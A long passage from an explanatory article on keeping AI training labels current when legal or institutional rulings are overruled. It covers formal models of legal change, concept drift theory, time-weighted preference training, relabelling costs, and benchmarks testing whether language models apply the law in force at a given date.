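The right to bid is in this set but still holds, so deleting every conclusion in Dep(*b*) would remove too much. Dep(*b*) is instead a list of conclusions to check.

Some repeals cancel only some of a rule's past effects. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 rule under which anyone earning less than 5,000 euros a year counts as needy, and a second rule that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. Lawyers may argue that somebody earning 4,000 euros should keep the housing but no longer count as needy, because that status would now also bring medical aid. On this view, the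 repeal cancels the old rule's direct effect, the needy status, but preserves its indirect effect, the housing, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

Retroactive changes also require two dates, the date of the conduct and the date from which it is judged. Suppose a tax law in force from January 1 sets a top rate of 50%, and an amendment on February 15 lowers it to 30% for the same tax year. An employee who files on January 20 faces 50%, and a colleague with the same income who files in March faces 30%. Governatori and Rotolo therefore give each version of the law its own timeline of the past. A dataset can do the same by storing both dates. If the association annulled the March ruling in September, the August purchase would be "permitted" as seen from August and a "violation" as seen from October.

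### Repealing the power to make rules

A retroactive change can undo later rule changes as well as conclusions. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) describes a country where both a monarch and a parliament can make law. The monarch decrees that all fences must be white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power to make law, effective from before the decree, which also undoes the fence law.

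King and colleagues write laws as rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", including rules about which acts count as changing a rule. Each successful change creates a new version of the legal system, and the framework replays all past events under that version. For example, a monarch's past decree may no longer count as making law. Replaying events this way can produce a paradox. If parliament votes to retroactively remove the rule that lets it remove rules, then on the replay its vote has no effect, so the removal could not have happened. The framework treats such a vote as failed and leaves the rule in place.

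A change can also take effect only in part. In one of their case studies, based on British tax law, a government tries to replace a mild tax rule with an older, harsher one, backdated to the start. Human rights law forbids changes that turn past conduct into an offence. Repealing the mild rule harms nobody, so the repeal takes effect. Restoring the harsh rule would put past non-payers in breach, so that part fails, and the country is left with no tax rule. Anyone maintaining a dataset should therefore record a repeal and its replacement as two changes and check each one.

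*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) distinguishes limits on what a lawmaker *should* enact from limits on what it *can* enact. A government may be punished for passing a law that breaches a treaty, but the law can still take effect. A law passed without the required procedure never takes effect. The same distinction applies to rulings. Suppose the retailers' association had let a subcommittee decide disputes over small payments, then withdrew that power retroactively. All the subcommittee's rulings would become invalid, however good their reasoning. If the association had only criticised the subcommittee, the labels from its rulings would stay.

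### Removing a norm from a code

In the early 1980s Carlos Alchourrón, a legal theorist, and David Makinson, a logician, studied how to remove a norm from a legal code. Striking out one sentence is not enough if the rest of the code still implies it. Suppose the association's code contains two sentences:

- An agent may accept any term that lowers the price.
- An early-payment discount lowers the price.

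Together, the two sentences imply that an agent may accept an early-payment discount. To remove that permission, the association can drop the first sentence, the second or both. Dropping the first may also end the permission for bulk discounts. Dropping the second doesn't affect bulk discounts, but it means denying that a discount lowers the price, which is awkward. Logic requires dropping at least one of the sentences but doesn't determine which.

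Alchourrón, Makinson and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later turned this into a general theory. To remove an unwanted norm, one finds the largest parts of the code that do not imply it, selects the preferred ones, and keeps only what they all share. Here the largest parts are the two single sentences. If the association prefers one, it keeps that sentence, and if it cannot choose between them, it drops both. The theory became the basis of belief revision, the study of how to give up beliefs rationally. *Logics for Legal Dynamics* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2015) says that legal change inspired the field.

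Belief revision fits law imperfectly because it was built for sets of beliefs, whereas a legal code distinguishes rules from the facts of a case. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the problem with a rule that people with high incomes pay the top tax rate. If we store only the conclusions from a case in which Nino has a high income, and then withdraw the fact about his income, we are left with a rule that everybody pays the top rate. Rotolo (2010) was later less critical, finding in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* that, under some restrictions, methods that revise the rules themselves can capture important aspects of annulment and abrogation.

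In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) keep all the rules and change only which one prevails in a conflict. In their example, the Italian army rejects an immigrant's application because the constitution outranks the statute he relies on. His lawyer replies that the statute should prevail because it deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship. If a court agrees, the outcome changes but both texts stay the same, so a developer who looked only for repealed rules would miss the change.

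### A record of which ruling rests on which

All these models need a record of what each ruling depends on. For every ruling, the developer should store the earlier rulings whose reasoning it uses, the source of the deciding body's power, and any ruling it overrules. When a ruling falls, a program can follow these links to list every ruling that might be affected. A reviewer then checks whether each ruling on the list has other support, as the right to bid did. The May ruling on bulk discounts would go on the list in September, but it would keep its label if the board had also relied on a separate clause about bulk orders.

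The links have to work in both directions. Finding D restored A, so a developer who had deleted the March label in September would have had nothing to restore. (Getting the fallen rulings out of a trained model is a separate problem.)

Real opinions often leave these links unclear. A judge may cite six precedents without saying which ones the result depended on, or give two reasons without saying whether either alone would have been enough. Di Florio and colleagues take the relevance of one case to another as given and treat it as all or nothing. They treat authority just as simply, although they note that England's High Court may bind itself only in some kinds of case. The formal models can be used to work out the exact consequences of the links, but a person still has to read the opinions to identify them.

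Two careful readers may well disagree about whether C would have been decided the same way without B. If they do, the record should mark the link as "uncertain" and keep both readings. If B is later overturned, C goes to an expert for review and counts as "unsettled" until the expert decides.

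## What old labels cost a learner, and what relabelling costs

With a record of which rulings rest on which, a program can list the labels that an overruling may have made stale, but somebody still has to read those cases and relabel them. After a typical overruling, a developer can't reasonably skip this work, leave the old labels in place, and expect training to favour the new rulings as they accumulate. Learning theory gives fairly precise conditions for when that expectation is reasonable.

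### Changed rules and changed inputs

Concept drift is change over time in the correct label for the same input. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) calls a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability that conduct *x* gets label *y*, "real" drift. If only the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes, the drift is "virtual".

The board's September reversal is real drift, because the same discount gets a different label. Suppose instead that suppliers run short of cash in December and offer twice as many discounts. The purchasing agent then sees such offers more often, but the right response to each hasn't changed, so the old labels are still correct.

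Confusing a change in the inputs with a change in the rule wastes money on new labels. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated streams of 20,000 examples in which either the rule or the mix of inputs changed halfway through. After one kind of rule change, retraining on recent examples raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a change in the inputs alone, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

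Detecting real drift typically takes labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out, because unlabelled offers can look the same before and after the rule changes. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 examples, the alarm came 1,000 examples later. The institution that issues the rulings announces and dates the change, which gives a developer who works with them an advantage over the learners in most of the theory, who get no announcement.

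### What a learner does without dates

Suppose the March standard had lasted for years, and the board's file now holds 900 rulings that permit early-payment discounts and 100 later ones that find a violation on the same facts. The dataset has no dates. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "permitted". Standard training looks for the *p* that minimises

−900 ln *p* − 100 ln(1 − *p*).

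The minimum is where 900/*p* = 100/(1 − *p*), so the model gives the overruled answer a probability of *p* = 0.9. If the agent then acts on the likelier answer, it accepts every discount, and the 100 new rulings don't change what it does. A reward model also favours accepting. If each ruling becomes one preference pair, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

At 100 new rulings a year, the new answer would take nine years to become as common as the old one. This calculation is simplified, because later cases may differ from earlier ones in wording or subject, and a model can pick up on such differences. But the training objective doesn't give a label more weight for being newer.

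### How far back to look

One remedy is to ignore examples from before a certain point. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, compare the learner to a Rip van Winkle who wakes for one day at a time, judges one course of action, and hears the right answer just before he falls asleep again. If the world could change without limit while he slept, he could do no better than guess, because an adversary could toss a coin each night to decide whether everything was right or everything was wrong. Helmbold and Long therefore assume that the right answer changes for only a small share of cases between one example and the next. Their method keeps the latest examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. They prove that this method is close to the best possible for some standard families of rules.

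The difficult part is choosing how many examples to keep. With constants dropped, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the trade-off as

error ≈ √(*d*/*m*) + *mD*.

Here *m* is the number of latest examples, and the error is how much worse the learner does than the best rule available to it. *D* is the drift per example, and *d* is the model's complexity, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases it could label in every possible combination. As *m* grows, the first term shrinks, but the second grows because a longer window includes examples from an older standard.

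To find the best window, set the derivative with respect to *m* to zero. This gives *D* = ½√*d* · *m*^(−3/2), and therefore

*m* = (*d* / 4*D*²)^(1/3).

The best *m* is about 3,970 when *d* = 25 and *D* = 0.00001, which means the right answer changes for one possible case in 100,000 between one ruling and the next.

| Latest rulings used | Error from too few examples | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
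| 500 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.112 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| 3,970 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.14 |
| 50,000 | 0.022 | 0.500 | 0.52 |

Doubling or halving the best window adds less than 0.02, so a rough choice is good enough. Using all 50,000 rulings is much worse, even though little changes from one ruling to the next.

At the best window, the error is proportional to the cube root of *dD*, so halving it requires drift eight times slower. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that no method improves on this scaling in general. To stay within an error of ε, a learner can tolerate drift of only about ε³/*d* per example. Helmbold and Long's limit is higher, about ε²/*d*, because they assume that some rule in the family fits the labels perfectly at each moment. For an error of 0.1 and *d* = 25, the two limits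 are 0.00004 and 0.0004, so a learner with clean labels can tolerate roughly ten times as much drift. This is a good reason to correct clerical errors in the file too.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need an estimate of *D*, which nobody knows in practice. It starts with the latest example and doubles the window as long as the newer half resembles the whole. For yes-or-no labels, it compares them by reversing only the labels in the newer half and searching for a single rule that fits the combined set. If the standard has stayed the same, no rule can fit well, because it would have to give opposite answers to the same conduct. So if a rule does fit, the halves disagree and the doubling stops. The resulting error bound is, up to a constant factor, as good as if the learner had known the drift in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto,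 2024) deals with the related problem of estimating how often each outcome occurs, and no longer requires a fixed list of outcomes. That would matter for a board whose new policies add categories of violation.

The adaptive algorithm can also keep old rulings that a fixed window would discard. Suppose a board switches back and forth between two versions of a rule that differ only in a few borderline cases. A method that adds up drift will count every switch and shorten its window. The adaptive algorithm can use all the old rulings, because none is ever far from the current standard.

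But all these guarantees concern average error. If discounts make up 1% of the board's work, reversing the discount rule changes about 1% of the labels. The comparison may not detect so small a difference until the window is very large. Until then, the algorithm would keep the old discount rulings, and the model could get every discount wrong while its average error stayed low. If the comparison did detect the change, the algorithm would discard every ruling from before it, though about 99% of them would still be good.

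### Giving old rulings less weight

A gentler approach keeps every old example but makes it count for less. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common training method that skips the reward model and trains the language model itself on pairs of responses. It treats a comparison from three years ago exactly like one from last week. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, attach a date to each comparison and add one number, γ, between 0 and 1. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, minimises

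*L* = −Σ γ^(*T* − *t* − 1) · log σ(*h*),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, *t* is the time step of the comparison and *T* is the present. The function σ is the same one that turns a gap in scores into a probability in a reward model. The gap itself is

*h* = τ log[π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] − τ log[π(*a′* | *x*) / π₀(*a′* | *x*)].

Here *a* is the preferred response to situation *x* and *a′* is the rejected one. π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ those of a fixed copy from before training, and τ sets the scale. So *h* measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, a value used in several of the experiments, a comparison's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps.

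Son and colleagues also prove that, with *n* comparisons and a fixed amount of total drift, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/4). For standard methods it shrinks as *n*^(−1/2) when preferences never change, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data under drift instead of four times. The proof covers a simplified type of model and assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on the total drift, which determines γ. It also requires comparisons from every time step, which a review board may not have, since it might easily go six months without a discount case.

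The experiments with Non-Stationary DPO used Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, fine-tuned on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. In one set, the preferences came from a scoring model called PairRM up to a certain date and from another, ArmoRM, afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, ordinary DPO learned the old ones, and Non-Stationary DPO beat it by as much as 20%. In another set, opinions moved gradually from American survey answers towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-Stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The two methods did equally well when no preferences changed.

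These results are less encouraging for overrulings in some respects. The two methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the preferences changed, and an overruling seldom reverses that large a share of a board's rulings. In one group of tests, Son and colleagues set γ by a formula that uses the date of the switch. If the formula uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, comparisons from just before the switch keep at most 1% of their weight, which is close to deleting everything before a known date.

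They also scored the models only on ranking pairs of responses, and a model can rank well without writing well. In tests with deliberately flipped labels, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that ordinary DPO and one variant ranked pairs most accurately but had the lowest win rates for the text they generated.

The fine-tuning that comes before preference training may matter more than the discount on old rulings. Every method that Son and colleagues compared started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses from all periods, including the old ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the stances a model learns in this first stage largely survive later preference training on two popular datasets. If a developer discounts old rulings only during preference training, the model may therefore keep the old answers it has already learned.

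Son and colleagues found that adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference, even though a date ought to help by showing that "permitted in March" and "violation in October" do not contradict each other. One possible reason is that the test questions came from a later time step than any in training, so the model had to infer that the latest preferences should carry forward.

In the discount example, suppose the 900 old rulings are a year older than the 100 new ones, and weight halves every three months. After four halvings, each old ruling counts for 1/16 of a new one, so all 900 together count for 56.25. The new answer gets 100/156.25, or 64%, of the weight. An agent that acts on the more likely answer would now follow the new rule, but 36% of the weight would still be on a rule that no longer exists. Getting the new answer to 90% would take a half-life of about eight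 weeks.

Discounting old rulings is least effective just after the reversal, when the developer needs it most, because there are few new rulings to learn from. With one new ruling instead of 100, the same weighting gives the new answer less than 2% of the total.

### Old does not mean overruled

The main objection to discounting rulings by age is that age is poor evidence of whether a ruling still holds. Suppose the board's file also holds 500 old rulings that an agent may not accept personal gifts for its staff from suppliers. Nobody has challenged the rule for a year, because everybody knows the answer. Under the same discount, those 500 rulings count for about 31. If a careless contractor then adds 40 recent examples with the wrong label, the mistakes outweigh the correct rulings. The discount is likely to do the most damage to the best-settled standards, since they produce the fewest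 new disputes.

A ruling's age can also be misleading. In the chain of four rulings that ended with the council's forgotten decision, the oldest ruling governed.

Discounting by age makes more sense for opinions that shift gradually. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Among the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed 6–20% of the time on average. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to be answering partly at random. Nobody announced a change of mind, so a developer has to infer from the answers whether someone changed their mind or wasn't paying attention. Favouring recent answers is a sensible guess in such a case.

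An overruling leaves much less to guess because it happens on a known day, comes with reasons, and covers only some cases. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes severe real drift as a change over a large region of possible inputs, which forces a learner to forget and relearn a great deal. The discount reversal affects a small region that the board has described, and applying one discount rate to the whole file ignores that description.

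Later work on preference training mostly weights examples by reliability instead of age. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) presents a method that learns a weight for each comparison, and describes older methods that soften, filter out or correct suspect labels. These methods are designed for labelling mistakes and could easily fail after an overruling. In the discount file, the 100 correct labels disagree with the other 900, so a method that treats rare disagreement as error would suppress the new standard and keep the old one. A developer could avoid this by tuning the weights on a small set of cases labelled under the current standard, but that requires some relabelling.

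### What targeted relabelling costs

Relabelling the old cases uses what the board announced and makes the old files useful again, since only the verdicts have changed, not the facts. If the developer deletes the 900 overruled rulings, the model has 100 examples of the new standard. If experts relabel them, it has 1,000, and the √(*d*/*m*) term falls by a factor of about three.

A developer rarely has to reread all the existing data when guidelines change, although the usual complaint about relabelling is its cost. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling existing data after such a change is often impractical, and contrasts this with writing the policy into the model's prompt.

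*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform RedNote. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts got a different label. These figures give a realistic scale for a hypothetical file of 50,000 rulings, 10,000 of which need a new label. Suppose a search that looks for related wording and follows the links between rulings flags 15,000 of them, including 9,500 of the 10,000 that need a new label, and that an expert takes three minutes to read each ruling.

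| | Relabel nothing | Read only flagged rulings | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings read | 0 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Expert time | 0 | 750 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Stale labels left | 10,000 (20%) | 500 (1%) | 0 |

The search saves 70% of the labour and leaves 1% of the labels stale. Reading the other 35,000 rulings would take 1,750 more hours and find one stale label for every 70 rulings read, so it wouldn't be worth it for most purposes.

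The 1% figure understates the problem a little, though, because the 500 missed rulings are 5% of those the change affected, and they probably have something in common. Perhaps the supplier called its offer a "prompt settlement rebate", and the search looked for "discount". If the misses are spread evenly across the affected cases, a model trained on the file gives the new answer a probability of about 95% in those cases. If they are nearly all rebate cases, the model learns the new rule for discounts and the old one for rebates. An easy precaution is to read 350 rulings drawn at random from the unflagged 35,000. About five should be stale, and if they all involve rebates, the developer can search for "rebate" next.

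Human labellers also make errors. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) uses 3,962 tweets about content moderation that two trained assistants had coded independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for stance to 0.88 for relevance. If experts mislabel even 2% of the 15,000 flagged rulings, they add 300 errors to the 500 that the search missed. It may be better to spend money on second opinions in hard cases than on a wider search.

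Language models can do some of this more cheaply. As the title of the tweet study suggests, most of the cost of labelling with a model comes from sending it one text at a time instead of a batch. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) measured a related job, in which models revised the instructions for labelling biomedical texts. On one dataset this cost about $4 and took 28 minutes with GPT-5, and cost 25 cents and took 6 minutes with Gemini. Human specialists still produced better labels. For rulings, it would be sensible to have a model propose new labels for all 15,000 flagged cases and have experts read those where the model's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious. The experts should also check a random sample of the rest, because the model may have learned the old standard.

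When the board has simply reversed itself, a script can relabel the old cases by changing "permitted" to "violation" and swapping the winner and loser in each preference pair. If the board has instead added a $50,000 threshold, somebody has to find the invoice amounts before relabelling the cases.

### Rescoring stored experience

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, software often also keeps old verdicts in a replay buffer. The buffer records each situation, the action the agent took and the reward it earned, so that the agent can learn from the same experience many times. If the rewards come from a reward model, updating that model doesn't change the rewards already saved, which still reflect the earlier version.

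In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) ran into this problem with simulated robots. Their reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour and kept changing as more comparisons came in, so the agent was training on rewards from several versions of the model. Earlier researchers had avoided this by using methods that learn only from fresh experience, which take far more trial and error. Lee and colleagues instead rescored the whole buffer with the new reward model after every update. In a test with a four-legged walking robot, this step alone improved performance significantly.

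Experts don't have to reread anything during rescoring, because the reward model assigns the new scores. In the human experiments, people taught a simulated robot to walk on both legs with 200 comparisons, and each experiment took at most an hour of a person's time. The reward model trained on those comparisons then scored everything in the buffer. The purchasing agent's developer could do the same in September by retraining the reward model on relabelled pairs and then rescoring every saved transcript. The retraining has to come first, because rescoring with the May reward model would only reproduce the May scores.

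*PEBBLE* also allows ties in its comparisons, with each clip getting half the credit. A tie would have suited the board's March ruling, which permitted the discount without requiring it.

Lee and colleagues' reward model changed because it was learning more about a fixed goal, whereas the board changed the goal. The arithmetic of rescoring is the same in both cases, but a change of goal can leave the buffer short of relevant examples. From May to September the agent accepted nearly every discount, so its saved transcripts contain hundreds of acceptances and hardly any cases in which it stopped to ask. Rescoring can mark those acceptances as violations, but it can't supply examples of how to ask the retailer well, such as which details to include or how long to wait for a reply before the discount expires. The developer has to let the agent practise under the new rule or write those examples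 by hand.

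## Tests of whether models know which rule is in force

Relabelling and retraining would matter less if a model could detect on its own that a rule had changed. The purchasing agent might read the September decision and recognize that it reverses the March one, or it might have learned of the reversal in its general training. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with court opinions and statutes, because those change publicly and on known dates.

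### Recognising an overruling in the text

LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal tasks for language models, includes an early and very simple test. The model reads one sentence from a court opinion and answers whether it overrules an earlier decision. This measures whether a model recognises the language of overruling. The model doesn't have to find the sentence in the opinion or identify which case was overruled.

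In practice, the sentence that overrules a precedent appears within a long opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. They used 236 pairs of an overruling decision and what it overruled. The pairs come from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, a Congressional Research Service reference work. The list includes only cases that a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling.

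Each pair produced three tasks. For example, *Hohn v. United States* (1998) overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945), so the models had to answer:

1. Which case did *Hohn* overrule?
2. Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? (True, false or unknown; the right answer is always "true".)
3. Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? (The right answer is always "false", since a 1945 decision can't overrule one from 1998.)

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
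|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The prompt always included the opinion that announced the overruling, so a model with no prior information about either case could have scored 100%. The scores therefore measure reading comprehension, not memory of the cases.

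Some wrong answers were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier decisions, and a model that named only one got no credit. This scoring is strict, but it suits relabeling data, where a missed case keeps its outdated labels. Other answers named a case that the overruling opinion only cited, or one that it never mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled.

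Older opinions were harder. GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82% of pairs from 1954–2025, 54% from 1882–1953 and 35% from 1810–1881. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from archaic terms, old citation styles and mostly modern training data. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right. The middle group has 65, so the drop from 82% to 54% is more reliable. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 75% in the latest period to 72% in the middle one, so old language doesn't lower every model's accuracy as much.

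The second task is hard to interpret because the models' ranking depends on whether "unknown" answers are counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" for 100 pairs and "unknown" for 131, and got the other five wrong. GPT-5 answered "true" for 178, "unknown" for three and "false" for 55. GPT-5 therefore had more correct answers overall, but if we drop the unknowns, Gemini was right on 95% of its remaining pairs and GPT-5 on 76%.

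Which count is better depends on how the answers are used. Suppose a developer uses a model to flag overruled cases in a dataset, and an expert reviews every case the model marks "unknown". If the model wrongly answers "false", nobody reviews the case and the old label stays in use. GPT-5 would have left 55 overrulings unrecorded this way, compared with Gemini's five, but Gemini would have sent more than half of the dataset to the expert.

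A model may also answer "unknown" when it can find the answer. Gemini named the right cases in 173 pairs when it had to find them itself, but confirmed only 100 when the question supplied the name. In at least 73 pairs, therefore, it could identify the overruled case but didn't confirm it, so the task partly measures how readily a model commits to an answer.

It also has no negative examples. A model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly on the second task, and one that always answered "false" would have scored perfectly on the third. A better test would include opinions that criticise a precedent, or distinguish it (find that it doesn't cover the new facts), without overruling it. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) is a benchmark for classifying these treatments. The difference between criticising and overruling matters for labels because a criticised precedent is still in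 force.

### Overruled cases from memory

An agent often has to act without the overruling decision in front of it. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this situation in *Large Legal Fictions*. They gave models the names and citations of 279 overruled Supreme Court cases, without the opinions, and asked what year each was overruled. Only the exact year counted as correct.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. On questions about federal cases with checkable answers, they gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Those rates cover many kinds of question and are only of historical interest, since the models have long since been replaced, but the design of the overruling question is still worth examining.

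The question "What year was *Wolf v. Colorado* overruled?" gives away the most important fact, that *Wolf* is no longer good law. Only the year was scored, so a model that knew *Wolf* had been overruled got no credit if it was a year off, and one that didn't know could guess the right year. Dahl and colleagues also asked about cases that had never been overruled, and found more generally that models often gave plausible but wrong answers to questions with a false premise. Neither version matches the situation of an agent that is about to rely on a precedent when nobody has hinted that anything is wrong with it.

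Newer memory tests mostly use statutes. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best score was about 61%. When the question supplied a version and asked only whether it was in force on the date, the best score was 93%. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores. Still, it seems safer to show a model a candidate rule and ask whether it was in force on the date than to rely on the model to recall the right version.

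### Two opposite errors

A model can wrongly apply a repealed rule, or apply a new rule to events that the old one still governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a German benchmark built around these two errors, with examples that show how easy both are to make.

A landlord in Germany gives a tenant notice in February 2025. The tenant objects by email, and the landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. That was the rule until January 1, 2025, when the German Civil Code began requiring only "text form". An email satisfies this requirement, so the objection is valid. A model trained on older text is likely to answer that it is invalid.

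In the other example, set in March 2017, police stop a driver who smells of alcohol. An officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful, because courts generally judge conduct by the rules of its time, and the rule that lets German police order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offences took effect only on August 24, 2017. A model with only the current code would wrongly classify the order as lawful.

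How much harm each of the two errors does depends on the model's job. The purchasing agent would do fairly well if it tended to apply the newest rule, but an auditor's model with the same habit would misjudge purchases made under older rules. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of question hides this difference, so developers should ask for separate figures.

### Date-filtered retrieval

The German benchmark has 312 questions, chosen from 697 that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from dated versions of six federal statutes. A lawyer and two senior law students rejected the others, often because the amendment behind a question had changed only the wording. In the final set, 115 questions depend on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended, 113 need an older version of one provision, and 84 need several provisions, at least one in an older version. In one of those 84, an auditor's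 carelessness in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that uses the current text awards €200,000 too much.

Prior and colleagues tested each model in four settings: alone, with web search, and with two forms of date-filtered retrieval. In the filtered settings, a program finds the date in the question and discards every version of the law not in force on that day. The model identifies the relevant statute. One method then fetches the six passages closest in meaning to the question, while the other asks the model to choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The model receives the selected provisions and answers the question.

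A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, choice of provisions and choice of version. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers, and those scores closely matched the model's (a correlation of 0.85). The table gives the share of answers with a perfect score for version.

| Question type and model | Alone | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval (range of the two methods) |
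|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed after training: ChatGPT-5.1 | 14% | 17% | 73–75% |
| Rule changed after training: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5% | 56% | 70–71% |
| Old facts, one provision: ChatGPT-5.2 | 35% | 45% | 48–56% |
| Old facts, one provision: Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 63% | 68–73% |
| Old facts, one provision: DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 15% | 47–48% |
| Old facts, several provisions: ChatGPT-5.2 | 18% | 31% | 40–50% |
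| Old facts, several provisions: Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 58% | 52–67% |

ChatGPT-5.1's 14% was bound to be low, because a model's training data can't include later amendments. The prompt supplied a fixed sentence for declining to answer, which ChatGPT-5.1 never used and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used for 22 of the 115 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but none of its chains of reasoning was fully correct. Many of the questions have two possible answers, such as "lawful" and "unlawful", so a developer who checked only outcomes would badly overestimate the model's knowledge.

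Refusals explain little of the low scores on old facts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions when it worked alone. Excluding those questions raises its share of correct versions only from 15% to 19%.

The date filter seems to have contributed most to accuracy. The two retrieval methods didn't differ significantly on the questions about recent amendments, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter for some of the questions. Web search has no such filter, and its results varied a lot between models. With DeepSeek V3.2, scripts ran the search and passed the snippets to the model, so it couldn't search again for an older version.

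The purchasing agent's developer could filter rulings by date in the same way, but this is harder with rulings than with statutes. An amended statute comes with a new text and a start date, but the September decision doesn't change the March ruling's text, so somebody has to enter the ruling's end date.

The German questions are also easy for the filter because their facts include a date. By contrast, the one-year agreement the agent might have signed in August has a signing date and eleven later payment dates, and a text pattern can't identify which of them determines which rule applies.

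### Is there a bias towards recent law?

Prior and colleagues looked for a general bias towards recent law and found mixed evidence. They split the questions on old facts into an earlier and a later half at October 30, 2014. Average outcome scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the later half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were statistically significant only with web search, where they were 0.20 to 0.24. This suggests that the bias comes more from search engines returning the current text than from the models themselves.

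A much larger Chinese benchmark provides strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022–2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They removed the courts' reasoning and asked nine models which provisions applied in samples of 100 cases from each half. A model gets credit for a provision only if it also picks the right version, and both missing and superfluous provisions lower its score.

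All nine models scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 82% on the new-law cases and 1% on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed.

The models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88–100% of the time, and they scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. But they didn't use this knowledge of the old law when given a case. Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive, without stating any rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 14% to 47%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 11%.

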